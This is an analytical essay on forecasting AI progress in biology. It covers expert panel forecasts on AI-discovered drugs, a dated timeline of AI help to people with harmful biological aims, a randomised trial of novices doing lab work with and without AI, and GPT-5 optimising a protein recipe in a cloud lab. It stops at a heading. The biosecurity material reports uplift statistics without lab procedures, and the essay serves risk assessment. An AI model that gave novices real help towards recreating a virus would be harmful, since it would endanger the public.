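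For such an expert, the scenario described a world in which AI had progressed much faster than expected, and part of the added risk came from everything else AI could presumably do in that world. If the actual result came about simply because the human teams scored lower than people imagined, an expert who learns this should raise the estimate by less than a factor of five. The superforecasters' smaller increase, from 0.38% to 0.7%, then looks more sensible, but there is no outcome to show which group was right.

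### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a fixed panel of people every month. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Sarma and colleagues consider a fixed panel useful because researchers can track each person's beliefs over time and so separate real changes of mind from noise.

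The panel (LEAP) ran its main survey on science from 18 August to 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 did policy research. Biology was not one of the categories, so the forecasts on medicine and drugs come mostly from people who know AI or its economic effects, whereas the epidemic study surveyed people who know biology.

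One question concerned "AI-engaged" publications, papers whose abstracts contain terms such as "deep neural network". An earlier study had found that about 3% of medical papers in 2022 were AI-engaged. The median expert expected 30% by 2030, and the middle half of experts gave forecasts from 20% to 50%. The public's median forecast was 24%.

The share would have to grow by a third every year to rise from 3% to 30% in eight years. Between 1985 and 2022 it grew fourteenfold, or about 7% a year. Experts with high forecasts replied that much of the growth in the fields the question covered had come after 2015, and that the share had surely risen considerably since 2022. Those with low forecasts noted that many medical papers report observations or clinical trials in which AI plays little part.

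The share of abstracts that mention AI would also be a poor measure of what AI can do. Several experts expected AI to become so common that nobody would mention it in an abstract, just as nobody now mentions using a computer. The share could then fall while the use of AI rises. An abstract that only criticises AI would also count towards the total.

### Drugs that AI discovered

A second question asked what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered. "Recently approved" means approved in the year in question or the year before. The results for experts were:

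| Year | Median | Middle half of experts | Share of variation due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 0.5% to 4.1% | 59% |
| 2030 | 5% | 2.2% to 10% | 59% |
| 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 52% |

The median forecast for 2040 was 45% among superforecasters and 15% among the public. The superforecasters' figure is a rare exception, since they usually expect slightly less progress from AI than experts do. One panellist with a high forecast expected superintelligent AI to have automated drug discovery almost completely by 2040, and another expected autonomous laboratories and models of many kinds of biological data to produce most new drugs.

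The last column of the table separates two kinds of variation. Each expert gave three numbers for each year: a median, a figure with a 25% chance of being too high, and one with a 25% chance of being too low. The institute fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined forecast then splits into two parts:

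total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

If one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance within each forecast is 100. The two averages lie 10 points either side of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half the total. Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split across all questions of this kind, with 51% of the variation coming from disagreement and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

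Disagreement accounts for a larger share in the 2027 and 2030 forecasts than in the 2040 forecasts, although experts should find it easier to agree about the near future. This is probably because they interpreted the question differently. Its detailed rules require "significant use" of AI in a process that probably would not have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. Experts with high forecasts mostly read this broadly, while some with low forecasts asked whether older statistical methods counted. Two experts with the same beliefs about drug development could therefore give different answers for 2027.

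Under a strict reading, the forecasts for 2027 look too high. Trials and approval alone usually take about ten years, but a drug that relied on AI methods from 2023 or later would have to get from discovery to market in under five. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that the US regulator had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

A median of 1.6% is equivalent to the sales of one or two average drugs. US regulators approved 50 to 55 new drugs a year in 2023 and 2024, so about 105 drugs would count for 2027, and one with average sales would make up about 1% of the total. More importantly, three-quarters of the experts gave a median of 0.5% or more, which means they saw at least a 50% chance that at least one AI-discovered drug would be on sale. Anyone who thought it more likely than not that there would be none should have given a median of zero.

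These forecasts may still come true if the institute accepts a broad definition. It will look for significant use of AI in each company's account of how it found the drug, and will ask a panel of at least five outside specialists to vote on doubtful cases. The answer for 2027 could depend on how the panel votes on one or two drugs.

In the written reasons, one expert seems to have misread a statistic. The question's background material mentioned about 160 AI drug discovery programmes, of which 15, or roughly 9%, had a product in clinical trials. The expert took as a base rate that 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, and concluded that a little over 9% of new drugs would be AI-discovered ten years later. But the 9% is the share of AI programmes that had reached trials, and it doesn't measure the share of drugs entering trials that were discovered by AI.

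Sales forecasts are also hard to interpret because a few blockbuster drugs earn a large part of the industry's revenue. A single successful AI-discovered drug could sharply raise AI-discovered drugs' share of sales, while twenty for rare diseases might hardly change it. A sales forecast is therefore a poor guide to how many drugs AI will discover, and an even poorer guide to when AI will become good at discovering them.

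### Limits that matter for laboratories

In Wave 2, experts also forecast what share of the panel would still name various weaknesses of AI as serious in 2030. The median forecast was 55% for limited metacognition, which includes failing to notice and correct one's own errors. It was 50% for both limited ability to generalise and poor performance in the physical world, 35% for hallucination (stating false information with confidence), and 20% for problems with long-term memory.

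Two of the three highest figures thus concern limits that especially affect biology, where models often face unfamiliar cases and experiments need physical work. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers on physical tasks ranging from 30% to 75%. A roboticist on the panel argued that a lack of data is holding back progress, because developers can't collect it until they have robots working in real settings. Others saw self-driving cars as proof that machines can handle the physical world.

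### How the forecasts have moved

The panel has not yet published an update on drugs or medical papers, but it has repeated a general question about how important AI will be to society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants gave probabilities for AI's level of importance on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

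Among participants who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. Over the nine months, 15% of the participants raised their answers by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. Much of this movement cancelled out, and some of it was probably noise.

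Actual results are more informative than these shifts in opinion. Progress seems to have been faster than most respondents expected on the virology test and in METR's measurements, both of which cover work that AI can do entirely by computer. The drug forecasts and the novice trial suggest that progress has been slower than expected on work that depends on patients or laboratory skills. These are only a handful of cases, but a reader of such surveys might reasonably move expert dates for test scores earlier without moving dates for new medicines.

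### A vote share that looked like a probability

The institute also misreported one of its first results. It had described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. In the moderate one, research teams use autonomous laboratories with human assistants. In the rapid one, AI systems do years of research in days, weeks or months and create cures for individual cancers.

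Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

Two forecasters can predict the same share of votes for "rapid" but give it different probabilities of coming first, so the survey's predicted vote shares can't be read as probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". This forecaster answers 23% and gives "rapid" no chance of coming first. Another thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 6% will. This forecaster also answers about 23%, the average of the two outcomes, but gives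 "rapid" a 20% chance of coming first.

A second problem with the original wording was that a scenario could fit best without everything in it having come true. The panel could pick "rapid" in 2030 even if AI had cured no cancers, as long as the other two descriptions fitted worse.

Readers pointed out both problems on an online forum in November 2025, and the institute changed its text. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Quoting the older figure as the experts' probability of AI-driven cancer cures by 2030 repeats the error.

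### Health in 2050 and 2100

The same scenarios returned in Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked for conditional forecasts about health. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these medians for experts:

| Outcome | In 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
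| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, by 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, by 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The forecasts for life expectancy look cautious compared with past trends. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. For the equally long period from 2023 to 2100, the experts expect less than half that gain if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect a gain of 16 years, only about a quarter more than medicine, public health and rising incomes produced in the earlier period.

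Deaths from infectious disease would fall by about 1.5% a year in the slow scenario and almost 6% in the rapid one. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference in the near term. They blamed the continuing deaths on poverty and weak health systems, which better drugs would not fix. Others thought AI could reduce poverty and so save lives indirectly.

Because the forecasts are conditional, the gap of more than a million deaths a year includes the effects of AI and of any other differences between a world with rapid AI progress and one with slow progress, such as more investment or fewer wars. Only one scenario can happen, so at most one column can ever be checked, and not before 2050. For now, the answers are most useful as a record of what informed people consider the main obstacles.

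### One person's timeline

Some forecasts published by individuals give more specific dates than any survey. *AI and Biological Risk*, published after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, divides the help AI could give someone with harmful aims into four levels, based on whether the user is an expert or a novice and whether the threat is known or new.

| Level of help | Median date in the post |
|---|---|
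| Experts, known threats | Already reached |
| Novices, known threats | Late 2025 |
| Experts, new threats | Late 2026 |
| Novices, new threats | Early 2028 |

For the first level, the post's evidence includes o3's score on the VCT and OpenAI's statement that o3 could help experts with planning. This is reasonable evidence that the information was available, but according to the post, scores on the test do not translate directly into real-world ability.

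The second date looks too early, at least for laboratory work. The writer had cited OpenAI's statement from April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, and Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out such help from Claude Opus 4. But novices in Active Site's trial gained no clear advantage from mid-2025 models. The trial is not conclusive, because it did not test models from the end of the year, and models might help with planning before they help with laboratory work.

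To estimate when AI would reach the third level, the writer used METR's measurements of software tasks, assuming that an AI able to complete complex eight-hour tasks fairly reliably could also help experts with new research. GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% reliability, and this length had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours after nearly two doublings, around April 2026. The length for 80% reliability had been roughly a quarter as long, so it would need two more doublings to reach eight hours, around December 2026.

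This part of the forecast has held up well. On that trend, the figure for 80% reliability would have been about 2.4 hours in May 2026. METR's result for Mythos was 3.1 hours, about six weeks ahead of the trend. In the same month, the institute's median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The individual forecast, made by extending a curve, was closer to the next measurement than a pessimistic reading of the panel's forecasts would have been.

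The link from software to biology is much weaker, and the post calls such measurements very weak proxies at best. General models' scores on OpenAI's DNA design test barely changed while their software skills grew rapidly. The post gives two more direct signs of the third level: AI companies report reaching related thresholds, and there are credible reports of AI-enabled biological discoveries. GPT-5's improvement to a DNA-copying method in December 2025 might count as the second on a loose reading. But it concerned a harmless procedure, and the post does not say how important a discovery has to be, so it is hard to say whether the third level has arrived on time. The fourth date is in the future.

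The timeline's main weakness as a forecast is that its thresholds are vague. It also gives median dates without ranges. If the medians are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their dates, but a reader cannot tell whether the writer would be surprised by an error of six months or five years.

### Questions on prediction platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems by fixing rules and deadlines. But the questions quoted in *AI and Biological Risk* are mostly about what companies will announce. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model with a "high" risk level or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2025. They gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce that one of its models was at safety level 3, and a 7% chance for level 4. According to the post, some of the questions it cites had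 few forecasters.

The answer to the 37% question can depend heavily on a company's choice of words. Anthropic had already said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 posed the risks that define level 3. A forecaster had to guess whether a precaution would count as an announcement, which has little to do with biology. A company could also raise its threshold, or become more cautious, without any change in what its models can do.

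A fourth question avoided this by using METR's measurements. Forecasters gave a 69% chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks by August 2026. This had probably happened by May, when Mythos reached roughly 12 hours at 50% reliability, if that length is still about four times the length for 80%. A similar question for biology could ask forecasters to predict the best score that an outside tester will publish by a certain date on a fixed version of the VCT, with the images required and a stated rule for counting refusals. This would measure only knowledge, but forecasters could learn within a year or two how accurate they had been.

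## Controlled trials, and forecasts of their results

A high score on a virology test shows that a model has practical knowledge, but someone still has to use that knowledge in a laboratory. Researchers can measure how much a model helps with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and then compare the results. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. It is also a good test of forecasting, because 77 forecasters predicted the result before they knew it.

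### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices from the Boston area worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models and were then randomly split into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

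The participants worked alone on five tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Three of the tasks were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is safer to study because it cannot reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

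| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the group with AI would have had the higher success rate.

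The successes were concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, so completing all three core tasks meant succeeding with both the DNA and the virus. If those two successes had been independent, about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks. Five did in one group and four in the other, which suggests that a few able novices did well at everything. A forecaster who multiplied the success rates for the separate tasks would have predicted too few finishers.

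### Signs of partial progress

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered measure, because researchers who choose an analysis once they have the data may settle on one that happens to show a pattern.

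People with AI also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this order put the probability that AI helped people advance at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

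The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and the difference was statistically significant. But leaving out people with poor attendance weakens the randomisation, and one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance.

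### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These were the median answers:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
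| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and none of the differences the institute tested was statistically significant.

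Hong's team had also been too optimistic. They consulted experts and ran pilot tests, then chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Both figures were further from the result than the forecasters' medians, so small pilots did not predict the result well either.

The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted ratio. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would still have been less than 1%. The forecast of 12% for people without AI was better. At that rate, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time.

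The ratio of the forecasters' overall medians, 2.25, lies inside the pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62. But that interval is for a typical single task, and the forecasters were predicting success at all three core tasks. For the core tasks together, the same statistical model gives an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which only just includes the forecast. If the true success rates were 4% without AI and 9% with it, a ratio of 2.25, the group with AI would still have fewer successes than the group without it about 7% of the time. A doubling of the success rate therefore looks too optimistic, but the trial does not rule it out.

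The virologists' forecasts look much better by this measure. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks, although a ratio of two medians can differ slightly from a typical virologist's own ratio. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may have had a reasonable idea of how much AI would help. A laboratory deciding whether to give trainees a language model needs the ratio, whereas a biosecurity agency also needs to know how many people would succeed.

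Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI came to think it was helping less. Like most of the forecasters, the participants without AI had not seen how the models performed on these tasks.

### How the forecasts changed

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 lowered this estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

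The forecasters also estimated how a future trial's result would change the outbreak risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate. The risk presumably rose by less than the fivefold uplift because an outbreak requires much more than these laboratory skills. Such estimates are useful to an agency because the forecasters made them before they had a result to explain away.

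The median forecaster now expected that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters agreed closely, with the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 running from 6% to 7.5%, but the result of a repeat could easily fall outside that range. In a group of 77 people, a result within it would require exactly five successes, and the chance of that would be about 18% even if the true rate were exactly 7%.

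Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial yet, although Active Site intends to run one. A trial of the same size could miss a substantial improvement. Hong and colleagues calculate that theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial. A trial that counted completed steps would need fewer volunteers, but people can complete more steps without finishing the work.

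Results from the UK AI Security Institute, whose novices completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, seem more positive. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone. However, people who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to carry it out, and success with a model is evidence of uplift only if people do worse without one. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells.

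### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month as the trial found much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, with AI for one task and without it for the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

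AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, overstates the difference because it is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise faster than accuracy does. The 3.4 is the number to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices, who had plenty of time.

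AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where participants with it scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper that contained the key information, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others. Uplift depends on what the comparison group can use, so a language model adds less when good videos and written guides already exist for a laboratory task.

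Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 28% on it and the best model scored 21%, but some participants had found questions from the test online, which may have raised their scores.

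*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, describes them as randomised controlled trials. That is only partly true of the computer study, because its ten non-scientists alternated between conditions in a fixed order. The difference in accuracy is too large for the fixed order alone to explain, but the laboratory trial has the stronger design.

### Why the evidence clashes

Experts and superforecasters made opposite mistakes within a year. In early 2025, the dates they predicted for the virology test were about five years too late. Later that year, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The two groups were not identical, but one person could easily make both mistakes by underestimating models' knowledge and overestimating how much it helps a beginner.

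A written test measures only part of what a novice needs. In the test, an expert has written a clear question that contains the relevant facts. In practice, a novice has to notice what matters, ask about it, recognise a wrong answer and then do the work by hand. In the laboratory trial, participants had to complete all three core tasks to succeed on the main measure. The forecasters' medians implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. AI raised the rate for growing cells by almost that much, but had no such effect on completing all three tasks.

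Refusals do not explain the difference between the two studies. The models used in the laboratory study had no safety filters, and 90% of the participants with AI in the computer study showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

Many people first explained the laboratory result in terms of tacit knowledge. There is some evidence for this, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and video may teach hand movements better than text. But Hong's team had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and it turned out to be the easiest core task and the one where AI helped most clearly. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, warns biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily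 on inexperience to prevent misuse.

Bad advice from the models seems to have been at least as important in the DNA task. This task began with planning, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly. Only 12 of them finished, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the task using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The 12 who finished were therefore 41% of those who could have succeeded, rather than the 21% implied by the original records.

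Better advice could have made a large difference. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. If all 60 had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better at the lab work. These numbers cover only people who had AI, so they do not show whether people without it planned any better. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group first requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

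It is harder to tell how much the participants' poor use of the models mattered. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph. Yet neither heavy use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of using the models more. In the computer study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring would have hurt people in the DNA task whenever the models' advice was wrong.

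The trial's low statistical power explains why it could not confirm a modest benefit, but not why only 5.2% of people with AI completed the core tasks when the forecasters had expected 27%. The age of the models could account for part of that gap. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and answer badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with these models might therefore find more uplift, and the forecast of 7% for 2026 may prove too low. However, the reanalysis supports this mainly for the DNA task. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, and hands-on skill could still be the main obstacle to producing it.

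Some newer benchmarks test decisions more like those people make in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks drawn from changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy images chosen for papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work.

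Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well AI agents decide what to do next in the laboratory, which every novice in the trial had to do. Their benchmark, *LabBench*, is separate from the older LAB-Bench. They took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave each agent the information available at the time, and compared its choice with the laboratory's. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice working alone would not know which hint to give. The laboratory's decision may not always have been the best one, so some of the choices that lowered the agents' scores could have been reasonable.

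### Results that arrive late

Trials take so long that developers have already replaced the tested models by the time the results come out. Participants in Active Site's trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 around the sixth week, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the work began.

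One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a post for METR that four new leading models came out during the trial's eight weeks, whereas an AI company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The writer therefore considers skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, scarcer than money.

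The post proposes running a large trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies can run on each new model, to check whether those tests still predict what people can do. Regular trials would shorten the delay but not remove it. If a trial started every six months and took eight months to report, the latest published result would come from a trial that began eight to fourteen months earlier. If each trial took four months to report, the range would be four to ten months.

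Findings about language models can become outdated in that time. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably. Most of those that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references. The bad advice in the DNA task looks like this kind of mistake. The difficulty of learning a hand movement from text probably is not, because a better model does not improve its user's manual skill.

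Researchers can test new models on old questions much faster than they can recruit new volunteers, as in the comparison of 2025 and 2026 models on the trial's planning work. This kind of interim check can show whether newer models still make a mistake, but not what a person would have asked after a better answer or whether that person would have finished the experiment.

According to METR's post, some delay is acceptable only where a company can reverse its decision. If a later trial finds a large uplift, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even for models a company still controls, the post recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build.

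## Evidence from automated science in operation

The novices in Active Site's trial had to do their laboratory work by hand, but in automated science robots do most of this work, so the results depend less on manual skill. To estimate when such systems will do ordinary biological research, forecasters can study which decisions existing systems made on their own, where people stepped in, and how long each round of experiments took.

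### A robot scientist from 2005

Efforts to automate biological research date back at least to the end of 2005, when a British group led by Ross King put a robot called Adam into service, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Adam studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It used a logical model of yeast chemistry and databases of known genes to propose which gene made which enzyme, then tested its proposals by growing yeast. In 2009 the group reported that Adam had made new discoveries this way. It could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

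Teran found in late 2025 that laboratory robots were still not widespread, although a forecaster who saw the robot scientist Adam succeed in 2009 might reasonably have expected such robots to be common within ten years. Adam's success was weak evidence about when robots would do other kinds of biology, because Adam relied on a detailed model of one organism and was used to answer a narrow type of question.

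### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that scientists control remotely through software. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's study, GPT-5 used one in Boston to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of extracted cell contents instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots made them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

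OpenAI's figure of 36,000 experiments counts the different mixtures in the whole project, including 29,527 from the six rounds. The robots ran four copies of each, or roughly 800 reactions a day, which is no more than Adam's stated capacity. Planning has changed more since Adam than throughput has. GPT-5 designed its first round from general knowledge, without any example mixtures or earlier results.

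People still did a good deal of the work:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choose the problem and the measure of success | People |
| Write the robots' protocols | People |
| Design each batch of mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Check that the robots could make them | Software |
| Prepare and load the ingredients | People |
| Mix, incubate and measure | Robots |
| Analyse the results and form hypotheses | GPT-5 |
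| Improve the ingredients between rounds | People, partly at GPT-5's suggestion |

GPT-5 wrote in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same mixture gave very different results. Ginkgo's staff then changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, and the staff bought those that were available to buy.

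The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Michael Jewett's group had published in 2025. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The $422 figure comes from tests in which staff remade promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher than in the robots' plates.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Cost per gram is cost per litre divided by yield. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the cost per litre fell by 23%, and about four-fifths of that saving came from using less of the two most expensive ingredients, cell extract and DNA. The set-up fixed both at lower amounts than in Jewett's recipe, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts. It did choose the other ingredients, which had to keep the yield high with less extract and DNA.

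The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and Jewett's paper in that round, while Ginkgo improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 then needed only three rounds and two months to set the record. But because the fourth-round changes came together, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from that of the paper or the better DNA and extract.

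Jewett described the new recipe as "broadly similar" to the old one, though he told Scientific American that the work was "a pretty big deal". There is some evidence that GPT-5 did more than copy, since it had proposed replacing an expensive group of ingredients with the cheaper one central to Jewett's record before it had access to his paper.

GPT-5 also had 24 times as many attempts over its six rounds as Jewett's group, which tested 1,231 mixtures. An ordinary optimisation program with the same robots, ingredients and number of attempts might have done as well or much worse. Comparing the two would show how much the language model added.

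Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates from the six rounds. That count covers only designs that had already passed the software check. They had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the check.

### Why this task suited automation

According to *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026), AI agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion fixed in advance. Here the criterion was a single number, the cost per gram. The protein glows, so a machine can measure it without human judgment. The reactions need no living cells, fit into standard plates and usually finish within a day. There are also too many possible mixtures for people to explore by intuition, which gives an advantage to a system that can make many attempts.

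Much of biology lacks these features. A researcher who wants to know why a tumour stops responding to a drug has no single number to optimise, and each experiment may take months. Even switching to a different protein can cause problems. The follow-up test on twelve other proteins detected six of them, although Smith and colleagues detected nine with a more sensitive method.

### Systems that propose hypotheses

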